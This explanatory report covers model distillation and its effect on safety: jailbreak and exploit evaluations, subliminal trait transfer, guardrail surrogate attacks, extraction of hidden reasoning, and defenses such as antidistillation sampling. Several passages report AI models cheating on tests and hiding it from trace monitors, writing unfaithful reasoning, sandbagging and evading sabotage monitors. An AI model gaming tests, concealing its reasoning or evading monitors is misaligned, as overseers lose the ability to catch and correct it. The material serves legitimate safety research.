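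When CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, the model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. It also resisted all 31 public attacks that try to hijack an agent through text planted in emails, calendars or documents. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working software exploits step by step. On sensitive biology questions, it complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. GLM-5.2 therefore has safeguards, but in cybersecurity they seem to depend on the user stating a malicious purpose.

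CAISI tested the American models with their filters on, as the public gets them, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without filters, as anyone who hosts them would. This is a realistic comparison of what a malicious user can get, but it doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 itself has weaker refusals than an American model without filters.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes, jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the network attack's 32 steps, and all 32 in one of ten attempts. The institutes had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so the results do not show how the models' safeguards compare.

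The most critical figures come from Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's next model in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result and chose the tests. Still, the finding agrees with what CAISI saw on exploit tasks in the previous model.

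None of this establishes that distillation weakened the safeguards. Neither government evaluation mentions distillation. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu's campaign took place over 17 days in June and July. If those days were consecutive, it began no earlier than June 15. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on June 16, so the model CAISI tested can contain almost nothing from that campaign, although Zhipu may have collected answers earlier or from other companies.

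A developer may also want weaker safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. The company also argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools for cyber defense. A company with that view might allow exploit work on purpose, because defenders also write exploits to test their systems. Tests of the finished product can't show whether the model helps with exploits because the developer chose to allow it, because the developer put too little effort into safeguards, or because the training data lacked refusals.

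Even if a distilled model inherited its teacher's safety behavior perfectly, this would offer limited protection if the model's weights were downloadable. CAISI points out that users can remove refusals from such a model by "abliteration", which edits its weights. Inherited refusals would mostly restrain people who don't modify the model.

### Refusals before and after distillation

Controlled experiments can separate causes that product tests mix together. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes the one closest to a real extraction. The target was Meditron-7B, an open medical model, and the surrogate was trained on its answers to harmless medical questions, with no safety examples. An automated classifier then labeled answers to harmful prompts as safe or unsafe. The surrogate gave unsafe answers to 86% of the prompts, compared with 66%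 for the target and 46% for the surrogate's starting model before this training. The surrogate had not learned the target's refusals and had lost many of its own.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found the same loss in several model families. The surrogates started from models that already refused harmful requests. Distillation on harmless tasks made them better at following instructions but more likely to help with harmful requests. The prompt template, the fixed text wrapped around each question during training, made the loss worse. The experiments used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the size of the effect may differ when a laboratory trains all the weights. Automated judges decided which answers were harmful.

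These two results suggest that a surrogate may refuse less than its target because it started with good refusals and lost them in training, rather than because it failed to inherit the target's. This could happen with harmless training data from any source.

*DART* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why surrogates fail to inherit safety behavior. It tests whether models can tell when a situation justifies treating demographic groups differently. The original model answered yes in 88.6% of cases, although only 50.7% justified it. Distillation taught the surrogate to reason about the context, but the surrogate also gave harmful answers. The paper hypothesizes that distillation may pass on explicit knowledge of a task but lose the unstated limits that kept the target's own answers safe. After further training to repair the harmful answers, accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 39.0% for the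 original model, and the answers were also less toxic.

Refusals of harmful requests are only one part of safety behavior. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models that had learned to reason through distillation with ordinary instruction-tuned models, and the averages moved in different directions:

| Behavior | Distilled reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
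| Stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Refusals of harmless moral questions | 32.0% | 0.5% |
| Leaks of private information, no examples in the prompt | 81.5% | 86.3% |
| Leaks after three examples of leaking | 49.7% | 96.5% |
| Leaks after three examples of protecting privacy | 5.1% | 22.4% |

The distilled models protected privacy better, but they gave more stereotyped answers and refused far more harmless questions. A single safety score would hide these differences. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the target's answers from that of learning to reason at length.

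Owners can use distillation to add refusals deliberately. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a target's internal activity so that it refused almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, then distilled it into surrogates built on four different models. The surrogates became safer without becoming overcautious on the same 805 instructions. Whether refusals survive distillation therefore depends heavily on the training data and method, and someone who only wants to copy a model's abilities has little reason to choose data and methods that preserve its refusals.

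### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Deleting every refusal and every harmful answer from the training data may not stop a surrogate from picking up the target's other tendencies. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and over 60% of the time afterwards.

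The same method transmitted harmful behavior. Cloud and colleagues used a target that had become malicious after training on insecure code, and they also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the surrogate's training data. The surrogate still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with under 1% for surrogates of ordinary targets.

The effect mostly disappeared when the target and surrogate came from different starting models. It did transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently began from the same weights. This suggests that the numbers affect the surrogate because its weights respond to training in nearly the same way as the target's, not because the numbers contain a hidden message about owls that any model could learn from.

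A short derivation shows why. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and suppose the target acquires its trait through one small training step d = −ε∇L(θ₀), where L is a loss that falls as the trait grows stronger. On some unrelated input, the target's output changes by about Jd, where the matrix J contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. The surrogate starts at θ₀ and takes one training step s to imitate the new output, with learning rate η:

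s = η · Jᵀ J d, so d · s = η · |Jd|² ≥ 0

The surrogate's step therefore never points away from the target's, so to a first approximation, L also falls or stays the same for the surrogate, whatever the input.

A toy model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. Its preference for owls is a + b, which starts at 2, and its answer to a number question is 2a − b, which starts at 1. The owner strengthens the preference for owls by raising both weights to 1.1, which also changes the number answer to 1.1. A surrogate with the same starting weights then learns to answer 1.1. Training moves a twice as far as b and in the opposite direction, giving a = 1.04 and b = 0.98. This raises the surrogate's preference for owls to 2.02, although it was trained only on the number question.

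Now suppose another surrogate computes its number answer as a − 2b + 2. Like the first surrogate, it starts with a fondness for owls of 2 and a number answer of 1. Training it to answer 1.1 moves its weights to a = 1.02 and b = 0.96, which lowers its fondness for owls to 1.98. Training on the number answer doesn't reliably copy the fondness for owls, because this surrogate's weights connect the two answers differently.

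The derivation covers one small training step and gives only its direction, so it cannot predict how strong a trait will be after thousands of steps. Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They gave this target model three extra outputs unrelated to digits, then trained a surrogate to match only those outputs on images of random noise. The surrogate recognized over half of real digits, provided it had the same starting weights as the target.

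Later studies differ on how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA. The paper reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, and that Schrodi and colleagues found it in Gemma-3-4B. It concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the paper is right about LoRA, laboratories that train all of a model's weights have less to worry about. However, LoRA cannot explain the effect in the digit classifier, which did not use LoRA.

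Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few "divergence tokens", the points where targets with different traits would have written different tokens. Ignoring those tokens in training mostly removed the trait, and so did small changes such as rewording the prompts. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) examines how the effect grows with the size of the target's fault. It adds a multiple α of a "refusal direction" v to the target's internal activity h, giving h + αv. A negative α weakens refusals, so researchers can make a target less safe by a chosen amount and measure how much of the change reaches the surrogate.

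*Imprinting* (2026) reports a more persistent effect. Researchers trained the same surrogates on answers from either the ordinary Qwen3-32B or a version that accepted harm more readily. Surrogates trained on the second version's answers were less inclined to avoid harm. The difference remained when the researchers filtered out divergence tokens, rewrote the answers, or gave the surrogates additional safety training. It appeared in both Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.1-8B. Granite belongs to a different model family from Qwen3-32B, so a shared starting model cannot explain all of the effect.

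The researchers also gave the surrogates a task in which the proper tool kept failing and a harmful one was available. When the harmful tool's name made the harm obvious, surrogates of the harm-accepting model chose it more often. The result depended on the tools' names and the scoring, so it is weaker evidence than the difference in the surrogates' answers.

Subliminal learning in the narrow sense is therefore mainly a risk for companies that distill their own models and anyone whose surrogate and target began as the same open model. A laboratory that copies a competitor's model usually starts from different weights, but that may not make it safe. *Imprinting* suggests that even filtered and rewritten answers can pass on some of the target's attitude to harm.

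### Surrogates of the safeguard itself

A safeguard is also a model that one can approximate. It mostly decides whether to allow or block something, so its output is much simpler than a language model's. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) built surrogates of the decision to refuse or comply inside open language models, the best of which had an F₁ score above 0.8. They had the models' weights, so a query budget did not limit them. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), which did not use weights, reports surrogates of the safeguards on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 that matched over 92% of their rules, for under $85 in queries per system.

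Plain fidelity is a poor measure here because safeguards block only a small share of ordinary requests. Suppose a filter blocks 100 of 10,000 requests. One surrogate blocks 80 of those 100, plus 100 requests that the filter allows. It disagrees with the filter on 120 requests, so its fidelity is 98.8%. A surrogate that never blocks has a higher fidelity, 99%. The F₁ score ranks the first surrogate higher, at 0.57 versus 0. A report on such a surrogate should give its agreement on blocked and allowed requests separately.

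A defender can use a readable surrogate to find out what a safeguard responds to. The surrogate might show that a filter blocks nurses' questions about overdoses because of a few words, or that it responds to stated bad intentions rather than the task, as GLM-5.2's refusals seemed to do in CAISI's tests. The defender can then send similar requests to the real safeguard to confirm the fault before correcting it. Such surrogates can also help attackers.

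### A protocol for testing a surrogate

To find out what a surrogate took from its target, a tester needs a control: the same starting model, trained in the same way on the same prompts, but with answers that did not come from the target. People could write those answers, or an unrelated model could. The tester then gives the target, the starting model, the control and the surrogate the same tests. The results might look like this:

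| Test | Target | Starting model | Control | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems solved | 80% | 50% | 62% | 72% |
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 90% | 78% | 76% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Owl named as favorite animal | 60% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

The surrogate solves 22 percentage points more problems than the starting model. Using the target's answers instead of the control's accounts for 10 of those points. The surrogate's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 14 points, but the control's fell by 12, so almost any training on these prompts would have caused most of this drop. Without the control, a tester would probably have attributed all 14 points to the target's answers. Unlike most of the drop in refusals, the surrogate's preference for owls came from the target.

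Refusal tests should include both openly malicious questions and tasks with no stated bad intention, and the tester should run them with filters off and then on. To test for hidden traits, the tester has to decide in advance what to look for and ask about it in contexts far from the training data. A tester who controls the target can make a more sensitive comparison by using a second version of it that differs in one trait, as in *Imprinting*. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much of any difference is due to chance.

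Only someone with the starting model and the training prompts can build the control. A government institute that downloads a finished model can measure how often the model refuses, but needs the developer's cooperation to find out whether distillation caused that refusal rate.

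## Deciding how much of a model's reasoning to show

A copier can train a surrogate directly on a language model's reasoning trace, the same text a customer reads to see how the model reached its answer. A gradient or a counterfactual first has to be turned into something a surrogate can learn from. Suppose a model solves a contest problem whose answer is 204. That answer is only a token or two long, so it gives a surrogate almost nothing to imitate. A 5,000-token trace provides 5,000 labels, which cover the choice of method, the intermediate results and the corrected mistakes.

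The Frontier Model Forum counts copying from reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Moonshot had specifically targeted Claude's traces in a later phase of its distillation campaign.

### What a trace is worth to a copier

In October 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of surrogates trained on full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 with surrogates trained on summaries of those traces. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, the surrogates scored 80.4% (402 problems) with full traces and 71.8% (359 problems) with summaries. The choice of test problems can't explain a gap this large, although repeating the training would also change both scores somewhat.

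The report by 许 does not name the starting model or give the amount of training data or the score before training. The missing score matters most. If the starting model solved 70% of the problems, training on the summaries added almost nothing, and hiding the full traces prevented over 80% of the possible gain. If it solved 50%, the summaries alone produced 72% of that gain.

OpenAI followed in November with an experiment on programming and defensive security, described in 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). The target was an "Astra-class" model, comparable to the strongest OpenAI sells. Two surrogates started as copies of the same model. One learned from the target's full traces and the other from the summaries customers see. Both then went through light reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems on its own and training strengthens whatever led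 to correct answers. OpenAI tested them on two security benchmarks, including ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as browser components.

| Test | Stage of training | Token budget per task | Score with summaries | Score with full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | Largest (about 520,000) | 26.2% | 36.0% |
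| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Largest (about 520,000) | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The surrogate trained on full traces did better whenever it had a large token budget for reasoning. With the small budget, the surrogate trained on summaries did better, probably because the other one had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. OpenAI plans to repeat the experiment with other surrogates and training methods. Like the report on Anthropic's comparison, the news report doesn't name the starting model or give the number of traces. Neither report mentions a surrogate trained on answers alone, so the two experiments don't show how much a provider would gain by withholding summaries as well.

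Both companies compared full traces with summaries used almost unchanged. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that summaries protect much less against a copier who puts in more work. They used an open target model, whose full traces they had, and a 3-billion-parameter surrogate from a different model family. After reinforcement learning, the surrogate improved about as much with training data derived from summaries and answers as with the full traces. They also obtained reasoning gains from the outputs of the Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 interfaces. They told all three providers, who approved publication.

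Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only solutions that the surrogate sometimes finds by itself. In their mathematics experiments, distillation increased the share of problems that a surrogate could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them reliably. A rough account of the target's reasoning may be enough for the surrogate to find a solution occasionally.

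OpenAI's results only partly agree. Reinforcement learning reduced the advantage of full traces from 11.8 to 7.8 percentage points on SEC-bench Pro, but increased it from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. The tasks were harder than school mathematics, the reinforcement learning was light, and the surrogates were probably much larger, so it is unclear how much summaries hold back a laboratory with a lot of computing power. A provider should expect summaries to make copying more expensive but still possible.

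### What a provider can return

In early 2025, a provider might still return the full trace. The s1 researchers, for example, got theirs by asking a Gemini model questions. Javaheri and colleagues note that by 2026 the GPT, Claude and Gemini models returned summaries instead. A customer can learn from a summary roughly which approach the model took, but has no original to compare it with.

A provider can also return only the answer. On some models, Anthropic's interface returns a reasoning block with no text and bills for the reasoning as usual. This gives the customer the least information, but a copier still gets some reasoning, because answers to difficult questions contain it. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof. A researcher needs every step, so a provider that removed steps to frustrate copiers would also ruin the proof for the researcher.

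The remaining option is to show full traces only to approved parties. In a blog post, *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, patrick (2026) writes that, according to Anthropic's documentation, users need an enterprise agreement to see the full text. With an agreement, the provider knows who is reading the traces and whom to hold responsible, which it would not know if someone used an account under a false name. But requiring one also excludes most small companies and independent researchers. Outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous behavior have a better claim to raw traces than most customers do, and a provider can give them access on separate terms.

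### How providers protect hidden reasoning

Hiding a trace takes more than leaving it out of the reply, because the model needs it later in a long conversation to build on what it has already worked out. Anthropic's interface therefore sends the reasoning to the customer's program in encrypted form. The program stores this text, which only Anthropic can decrypt, and returns it with each new message.

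Encryption alone was not enough to protect the models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, begun in early July 2026, whose operators manipulated interactions with the models to obtain the protected reasoning without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. According to 日本時事新聞, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on July 24 and 25, though this counts attempts, not successes.

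OpenAI and Anthropic responded by restricting when a model can use encrypted reasoning. *Preserved thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that each block of reasoning now works only with the conversation that produced it. If the customer's program has changed the instructions, the list of tools or any earlier message, the interface can reject the request. The customer can instead choose to have the model continue without the affected reasoning. GPT-6.2 discards such reasoning automatically.

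Both companies also limit which models can read a block. Older models, which tend to have weaker protections, cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic also allows only the organization that made the original request to use the reasoning.

Training and classifiers cover what these restrictions miss. OpenAI trains its models to recognize and refuse attempts to obtain their reasoning, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Separate classifiers check the customer's input and the model's output, including text sent to outside tools, since hidden reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier, described as close in strength to its safeguards against help with biological weapons. Accounts with repeated attempts face stricter usage limits.

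### Measured effects

Anthropic's early estimate is that distillers now extract 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the number is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The estimate can't include extraction that Anthropic has failed to detect.

Even a 99% reduction may leave a large copier with a useful amount of data. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July. One percent of that is about 1.5 million, more than the 1.2 million answers in the OpenThoughts training set. This comparison is rough, because Anthropic measured the reduction in tokens of reasoning and many of Alibaba's exchanges served other purposes. But the s1 experiment suggests that far fewer traces can help if they are well chosen.

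OpenAI measured how often attacks succeed. It had six AI models attack its systems, changing their approach in response to what they saw, with only the information available to an outside customer. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) gives the average success rates:

| Reasoning that the attack tried to obtain | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
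|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

At the rates in the first row, 16,000 attempts would have succeeded about 8,600 times against the original safeguards and 32 times against the new ones. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two tests, so the comparison cannot show which change caused the drop. The attackers were also OpenAI's own, and human copiers may find methods they missed. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has begun adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. Testing that model again would help separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the model.

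### What the protections cost

Anthropic says that its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. A company that sends a million requests a month could still have almost 1,000 blocked by mistake. Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, provided the safeguard's false alarm rate is below 0.1%. This discourages repeated attempts, but honest customers also pay for requests blocked by mistake. These mistakes probably affect some customers more than others, since a teacher who asks for detailed explanations looks more like a copier than someone who asks for translations. OpenAI's November statement gives no rate of wrongly blocked requests, so outsiders can't judge how much the fall to 0.2% affected its legitimate customers.

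Under the new rules, developers have to change their software. Programs that run for hours often shorten a conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or cutting long tool results, and such an edit now invalidates the reasoning after it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI warns in its documentation that the model may then have to reason again, which takes more time and money and can lower the quality of the answer. OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation without rewriting it, and offers its own compression tool, which preserves later reasoning.

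Anthropic introduced the check gradually. On Claude Fable 5.1, it applied by default only to accounts created on or after August 31. Anthropic's *Release notes* say that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 enforce it for every account, and that a conversation moved from one of these models to any other model loses the reasoning written so far. A customer who plans a task with an expensive model and carries it out with a cheaper one therefore has to put the plan in an ordinary message.

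Refusing distillers' traffic also costs the provider money. Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful revenue" on trillions of tokens by doing so. It acknowledges that doing nothing would be easier, because distillers are paying customers, and warns that distillers can move to models with weaker protections.

### What users lose

The main argument for showing traces is that they can reveal a mistake before it does damage. Suppose a company has an agent install an update on a server that has run out of disk space. The trace might read, "The old backups take up most of the disk. I'll delete them to make room." A person or program monitoring the trace could stop the agent before it deletes anything. A list of the agent's actions would show the problem only once the deletion had begun, and a summary might read only "freeing up space".

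O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, makes this case for complex tasks that agents carry out on their own. He writes that traces are not completely reliable, but that they are often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that customers pay for the tokens. patrick raises a related problem with record-keeping. He looked for his coding agent's reasoning in its log files and found a 600-character signature but no text. A company can log what its agent did but cannot produce the reasoning behind it if something goes wrong.

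Research supports the claim that traces help catch misconduct. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied an OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught 60% of the cheating when it read only the actions, and 95% when it could also read the traces. OpenAI still considers traces a potentially richer signal than actions and final outputs alone, according to Campus Technology's report on the GPT-6 Astra release, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

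### How well a trace explains the answer

A trace can look complete and still leave out what determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain option. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, and a complete trace would mention that. The traces mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

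Sometimes a trace describes a calculation that never took place. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the replacement models from *Circuit Tracing* to look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to do a calculation that required the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. These steps would have looked like an ordinary calculation to a reader, but internally the model had worked backward from the user's 4 to find a cosine that would produce it.

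Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what appears in its trace and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also found that Astra misbehaved less than Sol overall, which may partly explain why fewer of its traces were incriminating, but doesn't explain its ability to evade monitoring when told to.

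According to a secondhand report on the blog rentierdigital.xyz, Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Opus 4.8 considering how graders would score its work, and researchers found signs of this in the model's internal activity as well as in its written reasoning. If the report is right, the traces that were so useful for training surrogates also gave an incomplete account of what the model was doing.

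### Whether a poor explanation is worth showing

These findings suggest an argument for hiding traces. If a trace explains little but is very useful for training a surrogate, then an owner who shows it gives away something valuable and leaves the customer with a misleading explanation.

A trace can be good training data without being a good explanation. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained surrogates on traces that ended in wrong answers. Accuracy was only about 3% lower than with correct traces, while deleting or shuffling steps lowered it much more. The surrogates seem to have learned how to organize long reasoning, which hardly depends on whether the content is true. Javaheri and colleagues also found that training text need not match the target's hidden reasoning to be useful.

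Traces can still be useful as warnings even if they don't explain every answer. Suppose an agent misbehaves 100 times, and the customer can detect 60 of those cases from its actions alone. If the traces let the customer detect a quarter of the remaining 40, that adds ten incidents they would otherwise have missed. The evidence on faithfulness shows that a harmless-looking trace does not prove good behavior, but it gives no reason to ignore a trace in which the agent says it will delete the backups.

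A summary of a misleading trace is also misleading, and it may leave out the one sentence that would have alerted the reader, so unfaithfulness is not a reason to prefer summaries to full traces. The only advantage of summaries is that they give copiers less information, and the experiments with reinforcement learning cast doubt on how much less.

A stronger argument for hiding traces is that the provider can read them on the customer's behalf. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. This can catch serious misconduct without revealing the traces to someone trying to copy the model. But the provider looks for what it considers misconduct, and may not know that a particular customer's backups must never be deleted. It also has an interest in its product appearing to behave well. A provider could reduce the first problem by checking traces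 against rules the customer supplies and returning only an alert, although even alerts reveal a little about the trace.

Showing traces could also make them less informative, because a company whose customers read every trace has a reason to train its models to write presentable ones. When Baker and colleagues trained a model to avoid traces that revealed cheating, it kept cheating but eventually stopped writing about it. Keeping traces private gives a company less reason to train for presentable ones, but it does not guarantee that the traces stay informative. OpenAI hides Astra's traces and calls keeping them useful for monitoring a core goal of its research, yet they became harder to monitor.

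Providers therefore have a strong case for hiding traces from an anonymous customer who asks questions and can check the answers. The case is weak when a company lets an agent change its files or spend its money, because approved access to full traces is more useful to that company than a summary, and the provider can find out who the company is. Someone who wants to know why a model refused a loan gets better evidence from changing one fact in the application and asking again than from reading a trace, and this requires only the model's answers.

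## Altering answers so that they teach a copier less

A provider that hides its model's reasoning still has to return an answer, and a copier can train a surrogate on the answers alone. Some defenses therefore change the numbers or text that the service returns, so that a surrogate learns less from them but customers can still use them. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, state the aim as two conditions:

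A(surrogate) − A′(surrogate) > δ

A(target) − A′(target) ≤ ε

Here A is accuracy with ordinary answers and A′ is accuracy with altered ones. The owner wants δ to be large and ε to be small. For example, alterations that lower the surrogate's accuracy from 70% to 45% and the target's from 90% to 88% would meet the conditions for δ = 20 percentage points and ε = 2 percentage points. The owner can change only its own answers, one at a time, and doesn't know what model the copier will train.

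Ma and colleagues also require an altered response to keep the original's meaning, partly so that copiers don't notice the change. The two formulas don't measure this, so a solution to a mathematics problem can contain many nonsensical steps and still count as accurate if its final answer is right.

### Rounding, labels and noise

Rounding affects customers little but protects a simple model poorly. In the logistic regression example, a copier calculated the lender's exact weights, 0.8 and −1.2, from three probabilities with four decimals. If the lender rounds the probabilities to two decimals, the same calculation gives 0.77 and −1.25, and the copier could average out much of the remaining error with more queries. Rounding should work better against attacks that need very precise outputs, such as estimating gradients or calculating a neural network's weights from its logits.

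Returning only labels protects neural networks better, but Tramèr and colleagues still easily copied simple linear classifiers from labels alone. It also hurts honest users more, because refused applicants can no longer tell whether they narrowly missed approval.

Adding noise to explanations can remove at most the extra information that the explanations leak, because the copier still receives the answers. Oksuz and colleagues report that Yan and colleagues copied image classifiers using heat maps or LIME explanations, and that perturbing those explanations changed the surrogate's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Noise worked better on counterfactual explanations. Ezzeddine and colleagues generated them with differential privacy, a method that adds enough randomness to hide the influence of any single training record. The surrogate's agreement with the target then fell toward the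 level it reached without counterfactuals.

Differential privacy protects the people in the training data, so an owner may want to add noise even if it hardly slows a copier. Oksuz and colleagues cite a study of 15 explanation methods in which altering the explanations reduced what they revealed about who was in the training data by 46.5% to 95%. The explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

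### Antidistillation sampling

A language model's text has no decimals to round, but a provider can influence which tokens the model writes. Savani and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2025, antidistillation sampling, which Libon and colleagues describe in detail. The provider trains against a stand-in for the copier's model, a small proxy surrogate with weights φ. It first computes the gradient g, the direction in which a change to φ would increase the proxy's errors fastest. Then, before the target writes each token, the provider runs two versions of the proxy. One has its weights moved a small distance c along g, which makes it slightly worse, and the other has them moved the opposite way, which makes it slightly better. Each possible token y gets a score:

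Δ(y) = [log p(y | φ + cg) − log p(y | φ − cg)] / 2c

The score is positive if the worse version gives the token a higher probability than the better one. Training the proxy on such a token would push it toward the worse version. A small training step of size η on the token y changes the weights by η∇log p(y) and therefore changes the proxy's loss by about η g · ∇log p(y), which is roughly ηΔ(y).

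At a temperature of 1, the target then draws its next token from altered probabilities:

p′(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(λΔ(y))

The setting λ controls the strength of the defense, and λ = 0 leaves the target unchanged. Suppose the target is about to continue the sentence "To get the total, I", and three tokens have these scores:

| Token | Score Δ | Probability at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.05 | At λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
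| multiply | −10 | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| take | 0 | 9% | 13% | 14% |
| xD | 30 | 1% | 7% | 32% |

The useful word becomes less likely, and a meaningless one becomes likely enough to be chosen. This happens in practice. Libon and colleagues reproduce an altered solution that reaches the correct answer, 72, and then repeats "xD" over and over. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) found that about 59% of the average altered solution had no meaningful content.

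On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Libon and colleagues report that one setting lowered the target's accuracy by about 20% and the surrogate's by about 40%. The method also slows the target, because the provider has to run the proxy twice for every token.

### Other ways to alter a model's text

Ma and colleagues have a second language model rewrite each of the target's finished solutions. Another model proposes instructions for the rewriting model, and they keep those that most reduce the accuracy of several proxy surrogates. Surrogates trained on solutions rewritten with the best instruction scored below 20% on both GSM8K and the harder MATH collection, up to 61% lower than when trained on the original solutions.

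The target's own accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. The rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, corrected the target's mistakes, and it had about 120 billion parameters to the target's 7 billion. A company that owns the strongest model available has no stronger one to do this. So although the result seems to easily meet the second condition for this target, it doesn't show that rewriting would preserve accuracy for the models that copiers most want.

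DOGe, which Li, Tan and colleagues proposed in 2025, retrains the target model's last layer so that the model's choice of tokens differs as much as possible from a proxy surrogate's. This adds no computation per token, but the provider needs a different set of weights to change the strength of the defense or switch it off for trusted customers. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), Ngo and Chattopadhyay compared DOGe with their own method on Google's Gemma 3 12B. On 20 problems, DOGe lengthened the average solution from 247 to 1,465 tokens. Some solutions switched from English to Chinese and then repeated one character endlessly.

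Their own method, stylistic corruption, makes the target model write in a style that is hard to learn from. For each style, they calculated a vector v, the difference between the model's average internal activity when it answered in that style and when it answered plainly. The provider adds a multiple of v to the model's activity as it writes. In one style, the model starts with an unrelated topic. In the others, it commits to a wrong answer before correcting it, uses dense jargon, or thinks aloud in informal prose. The provider picks a style at random for each request. Preparing all four vectors took under five minutes, and solutions took 18% longer to generate.

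Mixing the styles lowered the accuracy of four surrogates by roughly 6% to 12% on GSM8K and MATH problems, and by much less on multiple-choice questions. After Ngo and Chattopadhyay removed endless and unfinished solutions from the training data, their method protected the target about as well as DOGe and antidistillation sampling did.

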